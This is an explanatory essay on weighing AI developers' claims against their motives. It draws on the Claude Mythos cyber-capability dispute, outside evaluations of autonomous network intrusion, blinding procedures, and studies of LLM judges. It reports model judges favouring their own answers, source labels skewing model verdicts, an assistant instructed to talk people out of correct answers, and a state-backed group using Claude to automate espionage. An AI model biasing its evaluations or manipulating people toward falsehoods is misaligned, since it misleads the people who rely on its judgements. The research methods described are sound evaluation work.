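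People who warned about Mythos could also gain from doing so. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity, observed that corporate security officers and the firms that sell to them have a rational incentive to emphasise the worst case. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that organisations rarely lose money by predicting calamity. Praise from Anthropic's partners in the security business therefore also deserves less weight.

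### What later evidence could answer

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had early access to Mythos Preview and ran its own tests. It reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and might take a person 20 hours. The model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. On average, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps, and the next best model completed 16.

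The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Martin compared the result to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. The institute said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. With only 10 attempts, the model's true success rate even on this network could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in May, though the higher rate could easily be luck. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before.

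The institute's tests measured attacks and did not count false alarms, but Anthropic's own *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22 gave some figures on them. Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. People, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6 percent of these were real flaws but confirmed only 62.4 percent as high or critical.

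That largely answers the objection about false alarms, at least for the findings that the model considered most serious. But nearly a third of the real flaws in the larger check were less serious than the model had estimated, whereas in April reviewers had agreed exactly with its severity rating 89 percent of the time. If the larger check's results held for all 6,202, about 3,900 would be high or critical, which would still support the claim of "thousands". Ottenheimer, a persistent critic, emphasised that people had checked only about 8 percent of the total. As with the 198 reviews, the percentage matters less than how Anthropic chose the findings that people checked, and the company didn't say that it chose them at random.

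On June 11, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the AI-progress research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and separated two abilities that much of the argument had treated as one. To assess exploit development, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some people had called the two models equal, and Epoch AI attributed part of the confusion to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5.

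The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. In April a reader of Schneier's blog commented that there was no flood of critical fixes, and so no evidence for Anthropic's claims. This was a good objection because it could be tested. Epoch AI then found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations was 142 percent above their 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million in free use at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much effort. The developers of curl, which is heavily checked software, had already run several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

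Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities weren't just hype, and that it had clearly advanced at exploits but not clearly at finding flaws. Much of the jump in exploits came from four sets of tests. Anthropic created one and supported the development of two others, and the AI Security Institute built the fourth. A sceptic could reasonably ask Epoch AI to repeat its calculation without the three Anthropic was involved in. The jump would be unlikely to disappear completely, because the institute's own results also show an advance.

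| Objection in April | Could later evidence answer it? | What the evidence showed by June |
|---|---|---|
| No false-positive rate | Yes | 9.4% of the checked findings were false; the rate for the other findings is unknown |
| No comparison with existing tools | Yes | Clearly better than earlier models at exploits; unclear for finding flaws |
| Only 198 human reviews | Yes | 1,752 checks confirmed most flaws but lowered many severity ratings |
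| No outside testing | Yes | The AI Security Institute found a real advance against weak defences |
| The company wants investment | No | Nothing, since this is true either way |
| The claims suit its image | No | Nothing, since this is true either way |
| "Fear-based marketing" | Only if it means that the claims were exaggerated | Mostly wrong about exploits, still open about finding flaws |

### Believers and sceptics by one standard

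Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* quotes a column in which Thomas Friedman of the New York Times accepted Anthropic's announcement and went beyond it. Friedman wrote that superintelligent AI was arriving early, at least in this field, and that if such a tool became widely available, any criminal could hack any major infrastructure system. Anthropic hadn't claimed that, and the AI Security Institute's tests don't support it. Friedman was right that the model was a significant advance, but he relied on the company's word and would presumably have written the same column if Anthropic had been exaggerating.

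Newport, a writer who is often sceptical of claims about AI, drew the opposite lesson and proposed almost entirely discounting what AI companies say until someone independent has verified it. This is defensible when a company makes a claim without evidence. But he also suggested that Mythos might be little more than the previous model tuned to do well on a few tests, and the evidence on exploits now weighs heavily against that.

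Newport was also less demanding of claims that he liked, and took Aisle's work on trust much as Friedman took Anthropic's. He cited the head of the AI company Hugging Face and a researcher at Aisle as separate sources for the finding that cheap models could do the same work. One of his readers pointed out that the head of Hugging Face was only repeating Aisle's result. The reader also quoted Aisle's admission that it had shown the small models the faulty code directly, often with hints, whereas Mythos Preview had to search whole programs. Recognising a flaw that someone has already located is much easier than finding it.

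Tom's Hardware made a simpler mistake when it reported that Mythos could not exploit any of the flaws it found in Linux. Anthropic had described an attack in which the model combined several of them to take complete control of a machine. A reader who wanted to believe that Anthropic's claims were a sales pitch would have had little reason to check the report.

Schneier and Lie handled the case best. They said what they didn't know and why it mattered, and they didn't need to guess what Anthropic wanted. When the figures came out in May, they could use them to check their objection, whereas someone who had objected only that the company wanted to sell shares could not.

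### When outsiders have less to check

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Tom's Hardware lists the report among the alarming publications that it thinks help Anthropic's sales. Some security researchers complained that the report left out the usual technical details, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other organisations could have used to search their own records for the same intruders.

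The institute could test Mythos Preview itself, but nobody could rerun a spying campaign that was over. Anthropic held the logs and didn't name the victims. Readers had little besides the company's word, so its motives deserved more weight than in the Mythos case. Even so, this only justified leaving their opinion roughly unchanged. The missing traces weren't evidence that Anthropic had made the campaign up, and confirmation from a victim or a government agency would have been better evidence than any speculation about why the company published.

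### Using a motive as evidence

Suppose Ruth and Daniel have to advise their hospital in April 2026 on whether Mythos is a reason to install security updates faster. Daniel thinks the announcement is marketing, and Ruth thinks it is a public service. They should first list everyone's motives, including those of the people they agree with, and then write down what each motive predicts.

| Who | Motive | What they would say anyway | What would suggest that the motive distorted the claim |
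|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Attract investors | The model is a leap forward | Outside testers find no jump over earlier models |
| Anthropic | Protect its image | The model is too dangerous to release | It releases an equally capable model without better safeguards |
| OpenAI | Beat a competitor | The warning is marketing | Outside testers confirm the danger |
| Aisle | Promote its own system | Cheap models do just as well | Cheap models fail when they have to search whole programs |
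| Security vendors | Sell more protection | The threat is severe | The model fails against ordinary defences |

If Daniel can't fill in the last column for a motive, he can't use it to judge the claim. He should also consider whether the motive could push the other way. A company about to sell shares wants to impress investors, but it also has reason to avoid a claim that a government laboratory could publicly refute a week later. This reason is stronger for Mythos Preview than for the spying campaign, because Anthropic knew outsiders would test the model.

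Next, Daniel should replace "they would say that" with the missing fact that would settle the matter. The hospital needs to know whether the model can break into a network defended by people and software, not the number of flaws in open-source software or the rate of false alarms. The AI Security Institute said in April that it planned to build tests with defended networks. Ruth needs the same fact, since she can't infer it from her admiration for the company.

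They should then agree on what result would change their minds, before anyone publishes results. Daniel might write that if an outside tester sees the model take over a defended network in 3 attempts out of 10, he will support faster updates, whatever he thinks of Anthropic. Ruth has to choose her result more carefully, because a model that succeeds 26 percent of the time still has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing ten times in a row. Ten straight failures therefore wouldn't show that the hospital is safe. A hundred straight failures would be much more reassuring, because they would make a success rate above about 3 percent unlikely.

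They also need to agree on who counts as an outside tester. Epoch AI warned against treating the Glasswing partners as neutral, since Anthropic had given them free use of the model. The AI Security Institute chose its own tests, but it depended on Anthropic for access, and it may seem more important if the models it tests are dangerous. Daniel can still accept the institute as a tester if he would believe it whether it reported that a model was dangerous or harmless. If he would believe only one of those findings, he should say so before the test and find a tester he would believe either way.

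## Hiding the source before the first judgement

Even if Ruth and Daniel agree in advance on what would change their minds, they still know whose model they are reading about. With blinding, an organiser withholds the source label until each evaluator has recorded a judgement, then reveals it and lets them reconsider.

### The procedure

The organiser should be someone who won't be judging the analyses. The steps are:

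1. Delete names, logos and anything else that identifies the developer, including file names and document properties.
2. Even out the formatting, for instance by converting everything to plain text with the same kind of headings.
3. Put the analyses in a different random order for each evaluator, and keep the list of who produced what where evaluators can't open it.
4. Collect a verdict, a percentage for confidence and the reasons, and don't let anyone edit them afterwards.
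5. Reveal the source. Evaluators may change their verdicts, but they must write down which fact about the source justifies the change. The organiser keeps both versions.

In *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Khan (2026) followed the first three steps when five AI models ranked each other's answers. File names are easy to overlook when hiding the source. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) found that model judges scored the same document differently when it was named "Document_from_Claude" instead of "Document".

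An outsider can't normally check that a test was blind. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, propose that a judge publish a digital fingerprint of its score, mixed with a secret random string, before learning the author's name. The judge later publishes the score and the string, so anybody can confirm that they match the fingerprint. This proves that the score came before the official reveal, but a judge might still have guessed the name. Their evidence that names affect scores is thin. They compared 36 pairings of judge and author in two broad categories of question, and three showed a gap at the 5 percent significance level, when chance alone would produce about two. A hospital can skip the cryptography and have evaluators email their verdicts to a colleague before they learn the source.

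### Where the two stages come from

In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. According to *Biased and Biasing*, official investigators blamed the error partly on circular reasoning, and the FBI's laboratory responded by adopting a stricter order of work. Itiel Dror and colleagues call this kind of procedure linear sequential unmasking. An examiner records the features of the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print, so that knowing the suspect's features can't lead the examiner to see them where they don't exist. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* says the procedure also limits how far examiners may change their first analysis after seeing the suspect's print, and requires them to document any change.

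An expanded version applies to other kinds of expert judgement. As *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains, experts start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. They later see relevant information that might bias them, but never see irrelevant information.

A developer's identity is often both relevant and biasing, so the organiser reveals it late instead of hiding it permanently. Suppose Daniel first writes down m, the chance that a developer would report "safe" regardless of the test result, for every company on a list. He then reads an anonymous developer's report that its model is safe, and decides that the test, if honestly reported, would raise his probability that the model is safe from 50 to 82 percent. The organiser now reveals the developer, a company to which he gave an m of 0.1, and the earlier formula lowers his probability to 76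 percent. If he wants to lower it to 60 percent, he has to explain the other 16 points.

The system's conclusion can also bias an evaluator. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a perpetrator's face with three possible matches. They thought a candidate looked more like the perpetrator if they had read that he had committed similar crimes, or that the software had found a close match, even though the researchers had assigned this information at random. A hospital could therefore show evaluators the record of the 400 simulated requests before showing them the AI system's verdict.

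### A Nobel laureate and a novice

The most striking evidence that blinding changes verdicts comes from human peer review. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a real finance paper by two of the study's own researchers, Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and his former student Sabiou Inoua, who had 42. According to *Pandora's Box*, the team invited 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and 821 agreed.

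Some invitations named no author. The researchers randomly divided the people who accepted those invitations into three groups. All three received the same manuscript, but one group saw it under Smith's name, one under Inoua's name and one with no name.

| Author shown | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Smith | 23% |
| Nobody | 48% |
| Inoua | 65% |

The label gap is 42 points, far larger than most gaps in experiments on AI labels. Compared with the anonymous version, Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 25 points and Inoua's raised it by 17. However, this was only one paper, and some reviewers may have reacted to what Inoua's name suggested about his nationality, not only to his lack of fame.

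Huber and colleagues call hiding authors' names from reviewers "a minimum requirement" for unbiased review. Their experiment supports this on grounds of fairness, but it can't show that reviewers who didn't see the names judged the paper more accurately, because nobody knew whether it deserved rejection. Nahar and colleagues' experiment with logical fallacies is better evidence on accuracy, because readers judged comments more accurately when they had no label than when they were labelled as human-written.

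The name also affected who agreed to take part. When the invitation named Smith, 38.5 percent of people accepted, compared with 30.7 percent when it named nobody and 28.5 percent when it named Inoua. A hospital that names a well-known company when asking for volunteers to assess its new analysis may therefore recruit that company's admirers, and hiding the name afterwards won't make them a typical group.

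### Names that change a model's verdict

Organisations with thousands of texts to assess often use AI models as judges. These judges are easy to blind because the organiser only has to leave the source's name out of the prompt. Including the name can greatly affect their judgements.

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, such as lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement ten times, once with no source and nine times with a supposed author, such as "a person from China" or a particular AI model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

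When no source was given, average agreement was above 90 percent for nearly every pairing of judge and writer. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models, most in the one from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. DeepSeek's agreement fell by about 6 points overall and by 24 points on politics and international relations. On those subjects, xAI's Grok 2 fell by 14 points and OpenAI's o3-mini by less than 3.

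DeepSeek's model scored a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85 when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 similarly scored a defence of universal public healthcare 95 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from the USA", because it didn't fit the American system. Germani and Spitale infer that the models assume people share their government's position, and mark a statement down when it doesn't fit its supposed author. Two examples can't show that this explains the whole pattern, but in both the score clearly depended on something other than the argument. An organisation using such a judge to screen political analysis could penalise dissidents.

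*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write a blog post on ten titles and then pick the best post for each title. With no names shown, Claude chose its own posts 46.7 percent of the time. It chose the same posts 60 percent of the time under its own name, 54 percent under ChatGPT's and 18 percent under Gemini's. Across all the judges, false names moved these votes by up to 50 points, while scores for qualities such as coherence moved by no more than 12. All three models, including Gemini, tended to favour posts labelled "Claude" and mark down posts labelled "Gemini", which looks more like a response to the companies' reputations than favouritism towards oneself. The study used only 30 posts and reported no significance tests, so the exact figures are unreliable.

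Popov's larger experiment with newer models found smaller effects. He put six file names on four documents he had written and collected 10,944 scores for writing quality from Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Average differences between kinds of name were mostly 0.1 to 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but they varied a lot by document. Gemini scored an exam answer 0.24 points higher when the file name attributed it to "Chen" instead of "Sergey", but scored a book extract 0.35 points lower under "Chen" than under "Sergey". Averaged over all four documents, the difference between the two names was nearly zero. An organiser who tests a model judge for bias therefore needs many documents and should look at the result for each one as well as the average.

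### What remains when the names are gone

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* that hiding names was not enough to make model judges impartial. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising American physicians had submitted. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the names hidden and the order shuffled.

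A model might rank its own answer first because the answer is the best. To allow for this, the researchers measured bias as the average rank an answer received from the other seven judges minus the rank its own model gave it. If the other judges put an answer fifth on average and its own model puts it third, the bias is +2. The average bias was +1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places. When the researchers repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with every name visible, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

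False names moved votes by up to 50 points in the blog-post study, while true names hardly mattered in the medical one. The medical judges were about a year newer, and the clinical answers gave them more to assess than a 200-word blog post. The measures also differed, which may explain much of the conflict. Suppose the name "Claude" moves Claude's answer up two places with every judge. Outsiders now put it third instead of fifth, and Claude puts it first instead of third. The ranking has changed a lot, but the bias, measured as the gap between Claude's ranking and the outsiders', is still +2. Ansari and colleagues' measure can't detect an effect that all the judges share, which was the main kind of effect in the blog-post study. They are right that hiding names does little about self-preference, but their result doesn't show that names have little influence on rankings.

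The blog-post study also gives some support to the medical finding. With names hidden, Gemini chose its own posts 45 percent of the time, while the other two models chose Gemini's posts 7 to 12 percent of the time. With true names showing, Gemini chose its own posts 11 percent of the time and the other models almost never chose them. The gap between Gemini and the other models therefore shrank when the names appeared, although the other models' rates were already low and could not fall much.

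Popov's second experiment measured both effects on one scale, using 90 texts written by models. When the file name gave no source, Gemini scored texts from its own family 0.55 points higher than their quality and its usual strictness would predict. Putting its own family's name on those texts, instead of a competitor's, added only 0.16. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 0.34 and 0.02. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family's texts 0.28 points lower than predicted, and the name made no clear difference. For the two judges that favoured their own family, something in the text mattered much more than the name.

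Writing style is an obvious possible reason for models to favour their own work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed it by having ten models choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 instead of writing anything. The models then scored each other's choices on a seven-point scale. Without labels, they showed no self-preference (+0.003) after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges. Scores were 0.43 higher when choices were labelled "your own selection" than when the same choices were labelled "another language model", regardless of which model had made them.

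The +0.003 figure excludes two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. With all ten judges, the figure was +0.18, but a further analysis that allowed the bias to differ between judges again found no significant self-preference overall. Choosing story elements is also very different from answering a doctor's question, and Ansari and colleagues suggest that models may share reasoning habits or preferred kinds of evidence as well as a style. Together, though, the experiments suggest that a name and a recognisable way of writing can each bias a judge without the other. Blinding removes only the effect of the name, so an organisation should also avoid using a model to judge its own work and should report each judge's results separately.

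### When evaluators guess the source

People can also recognise a source when its name is hidden. Popov points out that when the economist Rebecca Blank made the case for anonymous review in 1991, researchers didn't yet post their drafts online, where a reviewer can now find the author in seconds. An AI-generated analysis written for one hospital won't be online, but someone who uses the same chatbot every day may recognise the words it uses most. Everyone in the field would have recognised Anthropic's announcement of Mythos even without a name on it.

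The simplest way to test whether the blinding worked is to ask each evaluator, after the verdict and before the reveal, to guess the developer and say how sure they are. If four developers produced equal numbers of analyses, about ten of 40 guesses should be correct by luck. Sixteen or more would be correct by luck only about 3 percent of the time, so the organiser should take a result that high as a sign that the blinding partly failed.

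If readers can recognise a hidden source, that doesn't prove that recognition changed their verdicts. If Daniel rejects most of the analyses he attributes to a company he dislikes, he may be attributing them to that company because he thinks they are bad. To tell these explanations apart, the organiser can ask other people to guess the sources without judging the analyses. If Ruth and Daniel disagree mainly about the analyses that these people find easy to identify, recognition is probably affecting their verdicts. If they disagree just as much about the rest, the cause is more likely to be something else, such as different standards. Hiding names also can't remove the influence of a reader's own politics, as the anonymised ratings of political slant showed.

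To check whether a model judge can recognise its own work, the organiser can ask it which of two answers it wrote. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), replacing two words of a judge's own answer with synonyms made judges, especially the more capable ones, worse at recognising their work. But a judge that fails to recognise its own answer may still favour it. Ansari and colleagues told their judges not to try to identify the authors, and the judges favoured their own answers anyway. A better test is to compare each judge's ranking of its own answers with outsiders' rankings of them, before and after the edit.

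The test should use the same software as the real assessments. In a small trial with one document and one family of models, Popov found that the file name "Claude" raised the average score from 3.56 to 4.25 when he pasted the text into the prompt. When the judge opened an uploaded file instead, the same name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49.

### When editing changes the analysis

Removing every trace of style requires rewriting, which can make an analysis worse or better. An editor who changed the hospital analysis's only line about the missing hostile requests to "the requests covered normal use" would hide its main flaw from every evaluator. Khan instead asked the models for concise plain text from the start, but acknowledges that this may have changed how they expressed their answers.

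Length is especially hard to control for. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank about 1.3 places better. Cutting long answers would remove this advantage but might also remove useful detail, so it is safer to ask every system for the same length at the start.

An organiser who uses an AI system for the rewriting should choose one from a developer with no other part in the exercise. When Chae and colleagues repeated their labelling experiment with research proposals, Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style, and another Claude model was one of the judges. The rewriting could have made every proposal sound more familiar to that judge than to the others.

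A specialist who isn't an evaluator should check that the edited version keeps every number, claim and caveat from the original. The organiser can also run a trial in which half the evaluators see the originals and half see the edited versions, all without names. Suppose readers of the originals accept 80 percent of sound analyses and 30 percent of flawed ones, while readers of the edited versions accept 75 and 45 percent. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well evaluators tell sound analyses from flawed ones, has fallen from 50 points to 30. In that case, the hospital would do better to remove the names and leave the prose unedited.

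### When a claim can't be judged without its source

Judging some claims requires knowing who ran the test and what they had access to. Pardasani and Singh mention two such disputes. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics test on which it also reported its own models' scores, so readers wanted to know whether the company had seen the problems. Meta entered one version of its Llama 4 model in a public ranking and released another. A reader who saw only the scores could not have discovered either issue.

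An organiser can often supply this information without naming the company. The label could read "the company that built the model ran this test and chose the questions", or "an outside laboratory ran this test, and the company paid for it". Daniel then has most of what he needs to set m, and no reason to think about a founder's politics. The company's name and its record of past claims can come last. That makes three stages, with a verdict recorded after each, in roughly the order forensic examiners would use.

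The organiser can measure whether the later stages help by using analyses whose quality is already known. Suppose evaluators give 200 verdicts and change 30 of them after learning the name. If 22 changes correct an error and 8 introduce one, the evaluators are getting useful information from the name. If 8 correct an error and 22 introduce one, the organisation should act on the verdicts evaluators gave before learning the name.

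## Training evaluators with feedback on accuracy

With blinding, Ruth and Daniel reach their first verdict without knowing the developer's name, but they eventually learn it and have to decide how much weight to give it. Training is meant to improve that decision by repeatedly showing them how their judgements turned out. This requires them to state their judgements as probabilities and the organiser to have a way to score them.

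### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a person gave and the truth, counting a sound analysis as 1 and a flawed one as 0. A perfect score is 0, and someone who says 50 percent every time gets 0.25.

Suppose two developers each produce ten analyses, six of them sound. Ruth admires the first developer and says 90 percent for every one of its analyses. Each sound one costs her (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each flawed one costs her 0.9² = 0.81, so her score is

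(6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33

Daniel dislikes the second developer and says 30 percent every time. His penalty is 0.49 for each sound analysis and 0.09 for each flawed one, and his average score is also 0.33. Someone who said 60 percent every time would score 0.24.

Undue trust and undue distrust worsen the score equally here because Ruth and Daniel are both 30 points away from the true share of 60 percent. Anyone who gives every analysis the same probability gets a score equal to the square of their distance from the true share, plus 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The squared distance, 0.09 for both Ruth and Daniel, measures poor calibration, and the 0.24 depends only on the mix of analyses. To score below 0.24, a person has to discriminate by giving higher probabilities to the sound analyses than to the flawed ones.

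| Evaluator | Probabilities given | Calibration error | Gain from discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90% for all ten | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Daniel | 30% for all ten | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Someone who knows only the average | 60% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| A careful reader | 80% for five sound and one flawed, 30% for one sound and three flawed | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.16 |

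The score, where lower is better, also rewards honesty. If Ruth thinks an analysis has a 70 percent chance of being sound, her expected score is 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she says 100 percent.

An organiser shouldn't compare raw scores for two developers whose analyses differ in quality. If nine in ten of a developer's analyses are sound, anyone can get a Brier score of 0.09 by giving each one a 90 percent chance of being sound, without reading any of them. It is safer to compare the average probability an evaluator gave each developer's analyses with the share that were sound.

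### A training session

A session could run like this:

1. Collect old analyses whose answers are now known, on several subjects and with several kinds of flaw, and keep a third of them back.
2. Show the rest one at a time under the developers' names, and ask for the probability that each is sound.
3. Give the answer immediately and point to the passage that settles it.
4. After every twenty or so analyses, show evaluators their results for each developer separately.
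5. Test everyone on the analyses kept back, without giving answers.

In the fourth step, Daniel might learn that, on average, he rated one developer's analyses 80 percent likely to be sound and another's 35 percent, when 60 percent of each developer's analyses were sound. He would struggle to see this from the individual answers unless he kept a tally.

Each training analysis should carry the name of the developer whose system actually produced it. Training on randomly assigned names, as in a label-swap test, would teach evaluators that the developer never matters, which is false if one company's systems do better work. The share of flawed analyses should also match what evaluators see in their work. If half the training analyses are flawed but nine in ten are sound at work, evaluators may become too suspicious of every developer.

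Short sessions give unreliable results. If 60 percent of a developer's analyses are sound, a sample of 20 could easily contain anywhere from 8 to 16 sound ones. According to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), it often takes 100 or more judgements to estimate how badly calibrated one person is.

The final test should include at least one kind of flaw that didn't come up in training. An evaluator who has learned to check whether a test left out hostile requests may not notice that the system's developer chose which results to count. A second group should judge the same training analyses without seeing the answers, because people may improve from practice alone.

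### Learning whom to trust

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and say how confident they were. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

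In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, an assistant persuaded them 95 percent of the time if it had always been right, 80 percent if it had been right half the time, and 61 percent if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, students never saw the answers, and the figures were 90, 88 and 89 percent.

Those two experiments took place at different times and used fifth questions that students were unsure about. In a third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly chose which of 420 students would see the answers. To make students harder to persuade, they used as the fifth question the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 percent on average), and had the assistant argue for the wrong answer. Some students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint with the assistant's answer.

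| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Won over by conversation, answers shown | Won over by conversation, no answers | Won over by hint, answers shown | Won over by hint, no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

When people didn't see the correct answers, the assistant that had been wrong four times in a row did at least as well as the one that had been right four times (the ten-point difference could easily be chance). Its success fell to 21 percent when people did see them. This is strong evidence that people can adjust quickly to a source's reliability if they learn when it is wrong, and that they may not adjust at all otherwise.

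But showing the answers also made students more likely to believe a false claim from the assistant with the good record. It talked 67 percent of them out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38 percent of those who hadn't seen how good its record was. Following an adviser that has been right four times is sensible on average, but the feedback hadn't taught the students to notice when a particular argument was bad.

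Bare hints benefited from a good record about as much as conversations did, so students seem to have learned that the assistant's answer was a useful clue. Jones and colleagues found no robust evidence that the conversations built further trust, although a secondary measure of confidence gave weak evidence that they did.

In these experiments, feedback mostly worked by reducing trust that was high from the start. In a fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, the AI won 83 percent of first disagreements, when it had no track record, and 90 percent of final disagreements after a perfect one. That rise could be due to chance, but an exploratory comparison that adjusted for how often the AI was arguing for the truth found an increase from 74 to 90 percent. Human persuaders won 50 percent of first disagreements and gained almost nothing from a perfect track record.

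The students learned little about motives from accuracy feedback. Those whose assistant was always wrong rated honest mistakes almost as likely (5.7 out of 7) as the true explanation, that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9). An evaluator can use a developer's record to estimate how often its claims fail without knowing whether the errors are honest, but shouldn't treat a bad record as proof of dishonesty.

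Students who weren't shown the correct answers had some ability to spot errors. On the first four questions, which they had felt sure about, the assistant persuaded them 81 percent of the time when it was right and 48 percent of the time when it was wrong. But nobody confirmed that their objections were correct, and they kept relying on the assistant afterwards.

Ordinary experience with AI may make people more confident without making them more careful. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip, and deleted a key step from each plan the AI offered as advice. In an experiment with 300 people, those randomly assigned to receive the advice became more confident in both the AI and themselves. People who relied on the advice wrote longer plans, but they did not check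 it thoroughly and missed important information.

### Learning to trust the other side

The students in these experiments had no particular reason to dislike their assistant, so the results apply more to Ruth than to Daniel. Someone who starts out hostile to a source has to learn to trust it more, and may not want to.

*Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) reports three experiments on training people with feedback on accuracy. *Motivated reasoning or biased prior impressions* (Lois, Tsakas and Riedl, 2023) appears to be an earlier version of the same work and reports two. In each round, Democrats and Republicans made an estimate, received information from a member of their own party or the other one, and revised the estimate. Outside feedback let them learn which sources were reliable. At first they gave more weight to information from their own party, especially if they were strongly hostile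 to the other. Over the rounds, this bias shrank or even reversed as people of both parties came to rely on accurate sources.

Neither a political subject nor payment for accuracy made a difference. The researchers conclude that participants used party as a first guess about who was credible, and gave it up when they had better evidence. If that is right, Daniel's dislike might be easier to correct than it looks, provided he gets the answers. Participants learned less well when a source's reliability was more uncertain. This is a problem for judging developers, since a record built on last year's model may not apply to this year's.

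Other experiments found a more persistent bias. In *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019), Americans guessed whether coloured shapes were "blaps", a category the researchers had made up. Participants also saw guesses from four supposed other players and learned each time who was right. Two of the players were right 80 percent of the time and two were right 50 percent of the time. In each pair, one usually shared the participant's political opinions and the other usually didn't.

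Participants then chose whose answers to see. Choosing at random, they would have picked each player 25 percent of the time. In 30 percent of choices, they picked the player who shared their politics but was only guessing, and in 24 percent they picked the accurate player with opposing politics (p = 0.038). They also rated the guesser as more competent (69 out of 100, against 63 for the accurate player). They did this even though the players' politics had no bearing on shapes and they believed that correct answers would earn them a bigger bonus.

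The design probably made politics unusually hard to ignore. Participants saw the players' political opinions on half of the learning trials, and 57 of the original 154 people could not continue because they failed a test of which players were most like them, so those who remained had paid attention to politics. They also got no answers while choosing, so they could not correct a bad choice. Training sessions for evaluators would help more if they showed only a developer's name and results.

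The source of the feedback may matter too. In *Evidence resistance in polarized information environments*, 735 people across two experiments judged political headlines from a reliable and an unreliable source, and saw a fact-check after each one. They changed their minds about the headlines much as a rational person would, but were slower to change their trust in the sources, especially when they saw partisan labels or a fact-check went against their own side. People can dismiss a fact-checker as biased, so an organiser should get evaluators to agree on who will decide the answers before showing them any.

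### Learning how sure to be

Jones and colleagues measured whom people followed, but people can follow the right sources and still be far too confident. Calibration seems harder to teach. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites earlier studies in which neither showing people the answers nor scoring their probabilities improved calibration. One likely reason is that a single answer is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. If Ruth is 90 percent sure that an analysis is sound and it turns out to be flawed, she can tell herself that this was the one time in ten.

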